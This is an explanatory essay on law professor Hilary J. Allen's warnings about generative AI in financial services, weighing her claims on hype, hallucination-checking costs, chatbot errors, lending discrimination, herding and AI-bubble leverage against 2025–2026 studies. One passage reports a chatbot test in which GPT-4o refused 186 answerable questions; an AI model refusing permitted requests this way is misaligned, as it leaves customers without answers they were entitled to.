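# Hilary J. Allen's warnings about generative AI in financial services

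## Allen's work and the argument about AI hype

Hilary J. Allen is a professor of law at American University in Washington, DC. She studies fintech (financial products that run on new software) and financial stability, which is the ability of the financial system to keep providing payments, credit and risk management under stress. Since 2023 she has argued that the sellers of generative AI promise more than it can deliver, that its errors are costly to catch, and that careless use could hurt customers and help cause a financial crisis.

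Machine learning is software that derives its rules from patterns in data, rather than having a programmer write each one. A bank's fraud detector, for example, learns from past card payments which patterns tended to precede a fraud report, then flags new payments that match. Generative AI is machine learning that produces new text, images or code. A large language model (LLM), the technology behind ChatGPT, is generative AI trained on large amounts of text. It composes an answer piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the words so far. This basic procedure does not check the answer against the facts, so a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. The Roosevelt Institute (2024), an American think tank, warned that hallucinations inside financial firms could harm their customers, the firms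 themselves and the markets they trade in.

### From the 2008 crisis to AI

Allen practised law for seven years in London, Sydney and New York, according to her Just Security biography. In 2010, while she was taking a master's degree at Georgetown, a professor brought her onto the staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had appointed to find the causes of the 2008 crisis. She worked there from January to May, according to her curriculum vitae. The job left her with what she called "a healthy skepticism of innovation rhetoric" in a February 2026 interview with Barry Ritholtz on Bloomberg Radio's *Masters in Business*. Before 2008, she recalled, the sellers of complex new derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset) had told regulators to leave these products alone because they were innovative and the buyers were sophisticated.

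She did not apply that lesson to technology at first. She told Ritholtz that early in her career she accepted the industry's account of fintech as revolutionary and efficient, but then noticed that the people giving that account had something to sell.

Allen's first book, *Driverless Finance*, came out in 2022. In a review, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explained that the title compares fintech to a driverless car careening down the road and hitting financial bystanders. Most writing on fintech dealt with what an app does for its user, but Allen wanted readers to consider the combined effect of many such products on the financial system.

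In 2023 Allen joined the Technology Advisory Committee of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator. She spoke on at least four panels about AI in 2024. In May she discussed AI in client services at a meeting of the North American Securities Administrators Association, whose members are state and provincial regulators. In June she discussed AI and systemic risk at a conference of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, the group of US regulators that monitors threats to the whole financial system. In September she spoke about AI's effect on financial services on a panel for the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, and in November she discussed AI and investor protection with a committee of the International Organization of Securities Commissions. She makes most of her argument about hype in two works from 2025, the law review article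 *Fintech and Techno-Solutionism* and the free online book *Fintech Dystopia: A Summer Beach Read about Silicon Valley Ruining Things*.

Allen's curriculum vitae lists five appearances before Congress up to 2024, on crypto, stablecoins, tokenization and climate risk, and none on AI. Her degrees are in law, government and English literature. She is a specialist in how finance fails and how firms get around its rules, but her claims about what a language model can never do need support from technical evidence.

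### "Applied statistics"

Allen would rather not use the term "artificial intelligence" at all. The fifth chapter of her online book, *Fintech Dystopia* (2025), appeared on 1 August 2025 with "AI" crossed out in its title and replaced with "Applied Statistics", according to RSS Parrot's listing. The law review article credits that name to others and cites an interview with the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, and the Roosevelt Institute had used the same phrase the year before.

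Part of her reason is technical. Allen writes that machine learning software finds correlations in data, even weak ones, and turns them into rules for decisions without establishing causes or using formal reasoning. Suppose a lender's records show that people who apply for loans after midnight default more often. The software will use the hour of the application whether or not it has anything to do with ability to repay. If the lender then advertises to night-shift nurses with steady wages, the correlation no longer holds, and nothing in the software represents why it did before.

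The other half of her argument is that the word "intelligence" suggests something autonomous and free of human flaws, which makes people forget the staff behind it. As Allen (2025) points out in *Brave New World*, an essay for financial policy specialists, people write the learning software, choose and label the data, and tune the system to give some of it more weight. Many users still assume that the output is neutral and therefore needs less oversight. The underlying tendency, which psychologists call automation bias, is to trust a machine's output over human judgment. This half of the argument does not depend on how good the models are. Even if a lending model reasoned flawlessly, a company would still have decided what to train it for and whom to sell it to.

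Calling AI "statistics" can mislead, though. Danielsson (2024), in *Financial Risk Forecasting*, treats AI as "a rational maximising agent". On this view, it differs from traditional statistics because it gives recommendations and makes decisions as well as producing numbers. The distinction matters in Allen's own field, because a bank supervisor who hears "statistics" may picture a report on somebody's desk when the concern is software that places trades.

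Allen has also made her technical claim more strongly over time, while the evidence against it was growing. At a 2025 conference, recorded in the Cleveland Fed's *Panel Session* (2025), the moderator, Til Schuermann of the consultancy Oliver Wyman, called language models "just statistical models" and said they kept getting better. Allen agreed with the first point but disputed the second, saying the tools "can never get better than the data available to them." A few months later she told Ritholtz that there is "no reasoning" in these systems and that people increasingly accept that the models have "hit a wall".

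Language models had not hit a wall. The Lowdown Blog (2025), reposting an *MIT Technology Review* article that December, had already cited OpenAI's o1 and o3 as reasons to doubt that there was one. These were the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. During 2026, language models found proofs of mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades, and wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Formal reasoning means deriving conclusions from premises by explicit rules. A proof that passes such a checker is a clear product of formal reasoning, so the claim that these systems cannot do it is now false. These systems may still be statistical, but it no longer follows that they cannot reason, and Allen's argument depends on that inference. The limit set by data also looks doubtful, at least in mathematics,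 where developers can train a model on its own successful attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check.

AI's success with mathematical proofs weakens Allen's case about finance less than one might expect. Proofs involve no causes, so this success leaves open whether a credit model has found a cause or a coincidence. A proof checker also rejects every false step easily, while no such program can detect that a summary of a loan file left out the one fact that mattered. Allen could give up the claim of "no reasoning" and still make the narrower argument that skill at tasks that are easy to check does not establish reliability at tasks that are slow and expensive to check.

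In *Brave New World*, Allen called Silicon Valley's belief that statistical tools will one day reach general intelligence "an article of ideological faith". She may have to revise that too, because after the results of 2026 it is hard to call the belief only faith, though it is still a forecast.

### Techno-solutionism

The name matters to Allen because she thinks it encourages techno-solutionism, the belief that people can solve complex social problems by reducing them to engineering problems. The writer Evgeny Morozov popularised the concept in a 2013 book, *To Save Everything, Click Here*. Allen applies it to finance, and one of her examples is the small loan that carries a worker to the next payday.

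An entrepreneur who starts by choosing AI as the tool then asks what it could do for people who run out of money before payday. The answer will almost certainly be to score people on how likely they are to repay, and lend to those who score well. This approach ignores low wages, high rent and the lack of a public safety net, because they aren't useful in a scoring model. Allen compares this to risk managers focusing on the risk they can measure instead of the risk that matters.

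Allen told Ritholtz that some fintech lenders say AI screening sets them apart from payday lenders and that the law should treat them differently, yet they still make payday loans at comparable rates. Fees on such loans can amount to annual rates of hundreds of percent. When borrowers get into trouble, techno-solutionists reply that a better model will fix the problem and that lawmakers should wait for it. Allen thinks waiting does its own harm, because regulators lose the chance to influence the design, and by the time they act, the product has investors and customers who will fight any change. The promise of a technical fix also reduces pressure for slower remedies, such as a higher minimum wage.

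Allen's favourite illustration is Juicero, a wifi-enabled juice press that cost hundreds of dollars and had more than $100 million of investment behind it. The press squeezed juice out of pouches, which customers found they could squeeze by hand.

The story is a good one, but it was hand-picked. Techno-solutionism is a bad way to ask a question, but it sometimes leads to a useful answer. On the Cleveland Fed panel, Schuermann asked how banks could use this new technology to manage risk, which is the tool-first order that Allen objects to. He then listed jobs where he said AI had already proved useful: monitoring transactions for money laundering, research for credit decisions, and finding redundant controls. The list is weak evidence because he advises banks for a living and gave no measurements. But it is the right kind of evidence, since only a look at each product can show whether it works.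 Allen does not deny this. She gave fraud detection on card payments an "A plus" in the Ritholtz interview, and she accepts in the law review article that a technology may have merit as one part of a larger reform.

Allen disputes the claim that generative AI will make financial services more efficient. LLMs are expensive to build, and running them takes more money, as well as electricity and water. She reasons that the savings therefore have to come from removing the people who check the output, even though a bank needs those people if the output can be wrong.

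### Why venture capital rewards the habit

Allen attributes AI hype partly to muddled thinking and partly to the money some people make from it. Venture capital firms raise money from pension funds and other investors, buy stakes in young companies, and hope to sell a few of those stakes at a large profit. A fund usually lasts ten or twelve years. Finding and selling companies takes up part of that time, so a start-up has about five or six years to grow, according to legal research that Allen cites. The managers typically collect 2 percent of the fund's assets each year and 20 percent of its profits. On a $1 billion fund, the annual fee is $20 million, even before any start-up succeeds.

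These terms favour software, which can grow very fast, over a repair to the payments system that takes fifteen years and the cooperation of several agencies, however much good the repair might do. Venture investors also copy one another's choice of technology, so a founder who needs cash has good reason to start with the fashionable tool and then look for a problem. Allen notes that much of the money and excitement around crypto moved to AI after the launch of ChatGPT.

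Venture capitalists actively promote whole industries, lobby, and pay for start-ups to sell below cost. Allen's main example is Andreessen Horowitz, which backed a large share of the fintech companies in her book. Its co-founder Ben Horowitz announced in December 2023 that the firm would give money to political candidates who favoured "an optimistic technology-enabled future" and oppose those who wanted to "choke off" important technologies, including AI. In *Brave New World*, Allen adds that venture capitalists have little reason to examine their companies closely because they expect most of them to fail.

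Ritholtz offered Allen the usual defence that the market weeds out bad ideas, since most new companies fail and even the best investors make a hundred bets to get one success. Allen answered that this no longer works when investors can use their money to get around it. She thinks crypto should have died in 2022, but its backers spent money on lobbying and got friendlier laws. She agreed that the world needs optimists, whose stories attract money to new things, but objected to how much everyone else defers to them.

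This account convincingly explains why people oversell AI, but it is weak evidence about AI itself, since the same incentives have funded things that worked. The venture firms Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins, for example, backed Google in 1999. The account also fits start-ups better than Google today, which develops AI through its DeepMind laboratory and has no ten-year fund to pay back.

### Warnings of extinction

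Warnings about the dangers of AI can also be a form of hype. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and other industry figures signed a statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Allen suspects that such warnings "may be self-serving". If they are meant to distract, lawmakers who focus on extinction will pay less attention to fraud, discrimination and lost jobs, and may trust the companies to find a technical way to prevent the catastrophe. She also borrows the technology scholar Lee Vinsel's point that critics who attack exaggerated claims about a product help to spread those claims.

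Her wording is rightly conditional, because many of the people who give this warning have no stake in an AI company. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, both leading academic computer scientists, signed the same statement. Two months earlier, both had signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, which was unlikely to help the companies selling them. Allen's suspicion is reasonable when the person giving the warning also sells the product, but that motive does not make the warning false. The only evidence her article offers that talk of extinction takes lawmakers' time away from present harms is the signatures and a remark that Altman made at a Senate hearing.

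## Errors, the cost of checking them, and harm to consumers

LLMs make mistakes, and somebody has to spend money finding them. Allen's argument about present harms starts from this problem, which she sets out in a few paragraphs of her 2025 law review article. Much of what she says about customers follows from it.

### The efficiency argument

Because LLMs cost so much to build and run, Allen expects them to save money only if they replace the people who check the output. But LLMs hallucinate, often because they pick up false correlations from poor data. So where a mistake would be serious, experts should check the output, and their wages cancel out the saving. She accepts that a person and a model together will often give the most accurate answer, but thinks this accuracy "will be very expensive".

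Allen asks for experts only in high-stakes work, such as risk management and building investment portfolios. Most of the uses of generative AI that she says interest financial firms are more routine, such as customer chatbots, report summaries and compliance tools. How far her argument applies to these uses depends on how serious a mistake would be.

Allen asks for experts because people who don't know the subject are more prone to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. Suppose a customer writes that she never authorised a transfer, and the model's summary describes her as "unhappy about a transfer". The summary is fluent and not exactly false, but it omits her claim that she didn't authorise the transfer. A trained complaints handler knows that this omission changes what the bank has to do, while a temp with a stack of summaries to get through sees nothing wrong.

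Experts may also struggle to catch errors. Allen told Ritholtz that writing something correctly yourself is much easier than finding the mistakes in someone else's text. She said lawyers like to draft the contract partly because the drafter can hide things from the other side. She also expects employers to give reviewers more documents to check, since the reviewers no longer write them.

### A worked example

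An example with invented numbers shows where the argument holds. A bank receives 10,000 complaints. A clerk needs 6 minutes to summarise each one by hand, or 1,000 hours in total. If a model writes the summaries, the clerk needs 4 minutes to check each one against the original letter. In this example, she catches every mistake in the summaries she checks.

| Share checked | Hours spent | Hours saved | Errors missed if 2% are wrong | Errors missed if 0.5% are wrong |
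|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 667 | 333 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 333 | 667 | 100 | 25 |
| One in ten | 67 | 933 | 180 | 45 |
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 50 |

Checking everything still saves a third of the work. The saving therefore depends on checking being quicker than writing, whereas Allen's argument requires it to depend on removing the human altogether. If a careful check took 7 minutes, the bank would lose 167 hours by using the model.

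A better model does not shorten a full check. At an error rate of 0.5%, the clerk still spends 667 hours but finds 50 mistakes instead of 200. The time needed to catch one mistake is 4 minutes divided by the error rate, or 3 hours 20 minutes at 2% and more than 13 hours at 0.5%. Sooner or later a manager will stop paying for full checks, and may be right to if most mistakes take ten minutes to fix. But the manager counts the bank's costs, and the table leaves out the customer's loss when a fraud claim is put in the wrong pile.

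Checking one summary in ten misses most of the errors, but it lets the bank estimate the error rate. About 20 mistakes in 1,000 summaries suggest a rate near 2%. The bank could instead spend the same 67 hours checking summaries of the 1,000 complaints where a mistake would do the most damage. The table also leaves out the clerks' own errors. If clerks make mistakes in 3% of the summaries they write by hand, the unchecked model is more accurate than they are.

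In 2017, well before ChatGPT, JPMorgan reported that software called COIN could save 360,000 hours of lawyers' and loan officers' time in reviewing its loans, according to Brookings' *AI in the Finance Sector* (2025). Announced savings like this are hard to judge without also knowing how many hours people spent checking the software's work and how much the errors they missed cost.

### What it costs to run a model

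Newer evidence weakens the claim about running costs, at least from a bank's point of view. In *AgenticFinBench*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) gave 18 AI agents 230 financial questions taken from real users' requests. Each agent was a language model plus a program that let it search, fetch data and calculate. The estimated charge per answer ranged from less than a cent to 91 cents. The most expensive agent ranked twelfth for quality, and the second-best cost about 2 cents an answer.

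The top-ranked agent cost 31 cents per task. At that price, 10,000 complaint summaries would cost about $3,100, and summarising a letter is probably easier than the research these agents did. If the clerk earns $30 an hour, the 333 hours saved under full checking are worth $10,000, and the bank keeps roughly two-thirds of that after paying for the agent.

Allen could reply that these figures are prices, and that AI companies may be selling below cost, as the start-ups she studies often do. She may be right, but even if a 2-cent answer cost ten times its price to produce, that would be 20 cents, compared with $2 for four minutes of the clerk's time. This comparison doesn't address her point about electricity and water, because the bank's calculation leaves out most of the environmental damage.

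### How often the answers are wrong

Zhou and colleagues also split each answer into separate factual claims and checked them. They counted a claim as hallucinated only if nothing in the agent's own record supported it and other evidence contradicted it. All 18 agents hallucinated. Between 0.03% and 2.38% of all claims were hallucinated, but between 0.9% and 47.0% of answers contained at least one such claim. Much of this gap arises because long answers contain many claims. If each claim has an independent 1% chance of being false, a report with 50 claims has about a 40% chance of containing at least one false claim.

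One agent, running the model Kimi K3, wrote that shares in the toy maker Pop Mart were up 16.6% for the year, but the figures it had retrieved implied a fall of about 17%. Answers with such mistakes can otherwise look excellent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in a program called Pi, ranked first for doing the task well, but fell to fourth when the researchers deducted points for factual errors, because 41.7% of its answers contained a hallucination. This is good evidence for Allen's view that polished output needs to be properly checked.

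The best agents rarely hallucinated. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0.9% of its answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked first for overall quality, in 3.0%. Their full error rates must be somewhat higher, because the researchers did not count mistakes that an agent copied from a faulty source as hallucinations. Even so, a bank that tests its system and finds errors this rare has a reasonable case for checking less.

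Allen does not expect such improvement to continue. When Ritholtz said people assume that hallucinations will become rarer, she answered that they won't, and that the models "are as accurate as they are going to get". That is hard to reconcile with the spread from 0.9% to 47.0% among agents tested in the same year. Answers can also improve when the model stays the same. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored from 71 to 89 out of 100 for quality, depending on which of four programs ran it.

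Some evidence supports Allen. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models invent the names of software packages when they write code. The best of five models did so in 3.63% of mentions, compared with 3.59% for the best model of 2024. None of the five was among the strongest models of 2026, and the study covered code rather than finance, but some kinds of error evidently persist from one generation to the next. Extra training in finance may not reduce errors either. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) found that two versions of a model adapted to finance both hallucinated substantially more than the base model.

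Allen also assumes that the checker has to be a person, which may be the weakest part of her argument. *AgenticFinBench* used a language model to check facts. On a sample of claims, the model matched the final verdict of human financial experts about 92% of the time, both on whether the agent's record supported a claim and on whether the claim was true. Two experts working separately agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first question and 90% on the second. If a second model could narrow the 10,000 complaint summaries to 500 suspicious ones, the clerk would need 33 hours to check them instead of 667 hours to check them all.

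There is reason for caution about using one model to check another. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models from 2025 or earlier could find errors planted in Korean conversations about finance. Even the strongest struggled to tell the kinds of error apart and to recognise when a chatbot should have declined to answer. A second model may also share the first one's blind spots, so someone still has to test the checking model.

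Ritholtz asked whether legal knowledge would freeze in 2026 if AI took over writing legal briefs. Allen answered only in part. She said people had raised this concern mostly about music and art, and added that a model has no information from after its training data ends. That limit matters less if an agent looks up newer information. In one of the programs that Zhou and colleagues tried, however, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 56.5% of the questions with no recorded tool use.

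Allen was more concerned that young lawyers who rely on AI from the start will never learn to spot its mistakes. The same could happen to junior credit analysts. If a bank stops training them to save money, in ten years it may have nobody who can check the AI's work.

### Adoption and profits

In the fifth chapter of *Fintech Dystopia* (August 2025), Allen claimed that adoption was low. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found otherwise. It surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 81% were adopting AI in some form, 71% were adopting generative AI, and 52% were adopting agents, though more than half of the firms adopting agents were still running pilots. Only 14% called AI transformational for their strategy.

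The survey probably overstates adoption in the industry as a whole, because participation was voluntary and firms keen on AI had more reason to reply. Many firms also spent little on AI, with 53% spending less than $100,000 a year. Still, only a very skewed sample would show 81% adoption if actual adoption were low. Allen's claim fits deep use of AI better than use of any kind.

Forty percent of firms reported that AI had increased their profits, 43% reported no change, and one reported a fall. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), lead author Kieran Garvey concluded that AI is "already delivering real efficiency gains". He may well be right, but the firms were assessing themselves, and 55% of them said AI's value was hard to measure. The profit question also covered every kind of AI, including the fraud detection that Allen admires.

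Few firms had made their savings by cutting staff. Over three years, 13% reported net job losses from AI and 13% reported net gains, while the rest saw little change or were unsure. Ritholtz had suggested to Allen that AI would let firms do more with the people they have, and she replied that this was "not true, sadly". The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found some support for Ritholtz's view, since many firms described handling more work without a proportional increase in hiring.

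Higher profits do not refute Allen's argument, because a firm can also raise its profits by not checking the AI's output. The survey does not show which firms check efficiently and which have stopped checking. Of the firms surveyed, 70% named hallucinations and unreliable outputs as a top risk, and 55% named the loss of human oversight, including the danger that staff forget how to do the work by hand.

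### Wrong answers from chatbots

If a firm offers the public a chatbot without checking its answers, customers have to check them. Allen gives the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, when the airline's policy required him to apply beforehand. Air Canada refused to pay and blamed the chatbot, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered it to compensate him. Allen concludes that even fairly low-stakes customer service can lead to costly mistakes.

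That customer found out about the error because the airline turned down his claim. Someone whose bank's chatbot wrongly tells him he does not qualify for a refund will probably drop the matter, and neither he nor the bank will record an error.

Cho and colleagues provide a rare measurement of hallucinations in a working service, a Korean financial chatbot that bases its answers on retrieved documents. Human assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 answers for various faults. Experts then examined 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224 as hallucinations, which implies that about 21.9% of all the answers were hallucinations. This figure is an extrapolation for a single service, and the researchers do not name the model. They also count off-topic replies and needless refusals as hallucinations, and these made up about a seventh of the 224. But the two most common faults were invented details and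 answers to questions that the documents did not cover, and a customer is unlikely to spot either.

Making a chatbot more cautious can also make it refuse questions it could answer. In a separate test with 404 conversations, GPT-4o refused 186 times when the answer was in the documents, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so only 3 times. But Gemini gave an answer 44 times when the documents contained none, compared with 14 times for GPT-4o. A bank has to decide which of these failures its customers would tolerate more readily.

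Customers can benefit from quick answers at any hour, especially to simple questions where a mistake does little harm. In the Cambridge survey, 74% of firms were at least piloting AI in customer support, but the survey asked firms, not customers, about the benefits.

### Discrimination in credit

Allen argues that AI could amplify discrimination in lending. A lender can remove race from its data and still treat racial groups differently, because a postcode or a shopping habit may correlate with race. This concern applies to older machine learning as much as to LLMs. Even a model that predicts defaults well on average can turn down reliable borrowers from one neighbourhood because other people there fell behind on payments.

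The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 54% of firms were at least piloting AI for credit risk models, and that about two-thirds of all the firms did not monitor their AI for bias. Some of those firms may not lend, and failing to check for discrimination doesn't prove that it occurs, but a lender that doesn't check has no good basis for denying it. Unlike a wrong date in a summary, discrimination can't be seen in any single case. A clerk could read every rejected application and find each decision plausible, because the pattern shows up only when somebody compares groups.

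Some borrowers could benefit. A person with no credit history but years of rent paid on time might get a loan if the lender's model takes rent into account. Human loan officers discriminate too, and a model is easier to test for discrimination because a lender can submit the same application thousands of times with one detail changed. Among the financial regulators in the survey, 49% expected AI to support financial inclusion and 12% expected it to make inclusion harder. They split evenly on consumer protection, with 27% expecting AI to support it and 27% expecting AI to make it harder.

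### Advice and purchases by AI agents

Many people now take financial questions straight to a chatbot. The share of Americans who reported using AI to help manage their money rose from 10% to 55% in a year, according to TD Bank figures that Woods (2026) cites in *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo*. Lo, a finance professor at MIT, asked whether LLMs "have our back" and answered "no, not yet".

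Allen was talking about medicine and law when she told Ritholtz that people can't rely on LLMs for advice, but her reasoning also applies to financial advice, perhaps more strongly. The bank clerk in the example has the original letter to check against, while someone who asks whether to move a pension into shares is usually no expert and may not learn for years whether the answer was good. The agents that Zhou and colleagues tested were also weakest at investment planning, where they averaged 79 out of 100, compared with 90 on looking up data and calculating. The share of answers with a hallucination rose from 12.2% on the simplest questions to 19.6% on the most complex.

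Many people, though, would get no financial advice without AI. A human adviser may charge more than a small saver can afford, and may earn a commission on what the saver buys. An AI answer that costs a few cents and correctly explains why to pay off a credit card before buying shares could do a lot of good, even if the AI is unreliable on harder questions.

An agent that can trade or pay on a customer's behalf removes the pause in which the customer might have noticed a mistake. *AgenticFinBench* covered written answers, not purchases, so its error rates are only a rough guide to what such agents would get wrong. Regulators and firms also disagree on who should bear the loss. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 38% of regulators would place the main responsibility for AI on the regulated financial firm, but only 18% of the firms would. If the customer uses her own agent,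 made by a technology company, the bank can argue that it only carried out her instructions.

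## How AI could contribute to a financial crisis

Allen warns of two ways that AI could help cause a financial crisis. Banks and funds might rely on AI systems that all go wrong at once, or investors might have put so much borrowed money into AI companies that a fall in those companies' share prices would cause lenders to fail. Either could happen without the other. A bank that has never used a language model can still lose money on a loan to a data centre, and trading software can start a panic in a market unrelated to technology shares.

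### Rare events and similar models

Allen writes in a law review article that AI is poorly suited to predicting unlikely but very damaging events. She adds that widespread reliance on AI could make firms behave alike, which would undermine the assumptions in the tools' training data.

Rare events are hard for machine learning models to learn partly because the training data may not contain any. Ten years of daily prices cover about 2,500 trading days, but if a crash comes on average once in 30 years, there is about a 70% chance that those ten years contain none. A model trained on such crash-free data may estimate the tail risk (the risk of a rare event that causes very large losses) as close to zero. Adding older data gives limited help because each crisis has its own causes. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, argue that crises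 are too infrequent and too different from one another for machine learning to handle well.

LLMs might do better, since their training data covers 1929 and 2008. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and research fellow at MIT, described a test of this on a panel recorded in the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026). He and his colleagues gave language models seven thinly disguised turning points in financial history, from the Great Depression to the interest-rate scares since 2022. The models generally underreacted to the crises and overreacted to episodes where little was happening. Kedrosky thinks they learned this from people, who also predict worst at the extremes. He called the work "purely experimental", so the results are only an early sign.

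Models that behave alike can cause a separate problem, even if each one is good. Suppose forty funds each train a model on past trades, and each model estimates that its fund can sell $100 million of a certain bond in an afternoon without moving the price. This was true in the data because the funds sold on different days. If all forty models now react to the same warning sign, $4 billion of bonds reach the market in one afternoon and the price collapses.

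Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, build a mathematical model in which three things reinforce one another: forecasts that change the market they predict, herding by algorithms, and growing dependence on AI. In Danielsson and Uthemann's game-theoretic model, from *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), AI makes crises faster and more severe. This is partly because firms share data and partly because each has more reason to act when others do. For example, a fund that expects others to sell wants to sell first.

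Such models can show that a danger is possible but not how close it is. In another of Kedrosky's simulations, the market began to move in step, with one crisis after another, once AI traders made up about 6% of it. But those traders watched the entire market in real time and adapted to it, and the threshold might be much higher in a market with slower or more varied software.

AI could also make prices less informative, even without a panic. Thierry Foucault, a finance professor at HEC Paris who spoke on the same panel, explained that trading firms use AI to extract information from other people's trades. This makes original research on companies less profitable, so there may be less of it for anyone to draw on. Foucault and two co-authors found that US analysts' short-term earnings forecasts had improved, but those for two or more years ahead had got worse. They linked the change to new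 kinds of data that mostly help with short-term forecasts.

AI could also help financial markets. Thousands of bonds trade so rarely that their owners struggle to sell them quickly. Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* (2024) predicts that AI will make such markets more liquid, which would eventually give trading firms a larger buffer in a shock. Allen notes that most of the AI firms used for risk management and portfolios when she wrote her article was older machine learning. Her warning about firms using similar models therefore doesn't depend on LLMs, though LLMs could make the risk worse if most firms buy them from the same few companies.

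### A few suppliers

Allen argues that linking financial firms together can make finance more efficient in normal times but also raise the chance that they "will all fail together". She says the same could be true when just a few cloud computing suppliers, which rent out storage and computing power in their data centres, store critical data for all the world's financial institutions.

Others have extended this argument to the companies that make the models. Money and Banking points out that developing and running a leading model costs billions of dollars, so there will be few suppliers. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) list concentration and model uniformity among five features of AI that are relevant to systemic risk. *Good AI, bad for banks?* (Kerbl, 2025) compares assessments by five institutions, including the International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank. Supplier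 concentration and herding were among the four risks they raised most often.

If an AI supplier's service goes down, everyone knows at once, and banks can do the work by hand for a few hours if they have kept staff who know how. An error in a widely used model may go unnoticed for months. If the model underestimates the risk of lending to commercial landlords, for example, many banks will make too many of these loans, and each bank will look sensible because its competitors are doing the same.

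A bank that has spent months testing one AI model on its loan files can't replace it in an afternoon, and if every bank tried to move to the same rival during an outage, the rival might not be able to serve them all. Switching is easier for people using chatbots at home. In Krugman (2026), *bubbel trubbel*, a recorded conversation about the AI boom, the economist Jason Furman remarked that nothing seems to keep people on one chatbot, and that Claude will even help a customer move to ChatGPT.

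### Do language models herd?

In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk", according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). Hansen and Lee, two economists in the Federal Reserve system, then tested whether AI leads to herding in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). They used LLMs to repeat an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had published in 2009, in which the traders were 32 finance professionals.

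The traders deal in one asset, which starts at a price of 50 and will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time, and also sees what earlier traders did. The trader has to say in advance what to do after a good hint and after a bad one. Buying on a good hint and selling on a bad one counts as rational, because the trader is using private information. If most others have been buying, a trader who would buy after either hint is herding.

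Hansen and Lee averaged the results from Meta's Llama 3, Amazon's Nova Pro and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. They also ran a version with only a 15% chance that the asset's value had changed. Hansen and Lee (2026) presented the full results under the same title at a conference in June.

| | Finance professionals | LLMs | LLMs guided to maximise profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value certain to change: rational decisions | 45.7% | 61.0% | – |
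| Value certain to change: herding | 4.9% | 0% | – |
| Value might not change: rational decisions | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Value might not change: herding | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |

Without extra guidance, the LLMs did not herd at all. When they ignored their hints, they almost always traded against the crowd. This is good evidence against the idea that language models simply copy human panic, but the results are averages across models that differed widely. When the value was certain to change, Llama 3 made the rational choice 98% of the time, while Nova Pro did so only 38% of the time, less often than the professionals.

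But the LLMs' independence was partly a mistake. In sessions where the asset's value might not have changed, traders who received a hint knew that it had. The market maker did not know this, so it raised the price too slowly. In one session, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. A trader who worked out what the earlier trades implied would have valued the asset at 83, even after an unfavorable hint, and bought. Claude 3.7 used only its own hint, valued the asset at 30, and chose to sell.

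When Hansen and Lee then gave the models guidance on making the most profitable decision, herding rose from zero to 47.4% of decisions, and the average expected payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95. This result should worry supervisors, because a trading firm has a strong incentive to give its AI the same guidance. Herding can do some good, such as when depositors leave an insolvent bank, but it can also make prices overshoot and add to a rush of selling.

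The models had also picked up human associations with colour. When green marked good news and red marked bad, they made rational choices 98.5% of the time. When the colours were swapped, this fell to 50.8%, and in a quarter of decisions the models bought on bad news or sold on good news.

Hansen and Lee acknowledge that their experiment mostly doesn't test Allen's concern about similar models. Each trader received a separate hint, so traders who followed their hints often disagreed. If a hundred firms give the same news to the same model, they all get the same hint. Three of the four models followed their hints in every decision when the value might not have changed, so firms using them would have sold together without copying anyone.

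Other experiments give mixed evidence. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), LLM traders mostly kept prices near the asset's fundamental value (the worth of its future payments) and produced weaker bubbles than people do. But their final portfolios were also more alike than people's, which fits Allen's worry. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), AI traders behaved more like people. They expected recent price movements to continue, and they tended to sell winning investments and keep losing ones. Changing the instructions changed these habits, so firms' instructions may matter as much as their choice of model. Experiments with a handful of models can't show what instructions firms will write.

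### From AI shares to the banks

In *Will the AI Bubble Trigger a Financial Crisis?*, an October 2025 article for Project Syndicate, Allen describes the danger from the AI investment boom. She first cites the economist Noah Smith's worry about private credit funds, which lend directly to companies. Banks are funding these funds, which are lending money to build data centres whose owners might default if the boom ends. She then turns to hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds for institutions and wealthy people. Many hold large amounts of the same few technology shares, whose prices depend heavily on hopes for AI. Many also use leverage, which means they borrow money to hold more assets than they could otherwise buy.

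Leverage can lead a fund to sell heavily after prices fall. A hypothetical fund has $10 of its own and borrows $40 to buy $50 of shares, five times its own money. If the shares fall by 15%, they are worth $42.50. The fund still owes $40, so it has only $2.50 of its own left. To return to five-to-one, it must cut its holding to $12.50 by selling $30 of shares and using the proceeds to repay debt.

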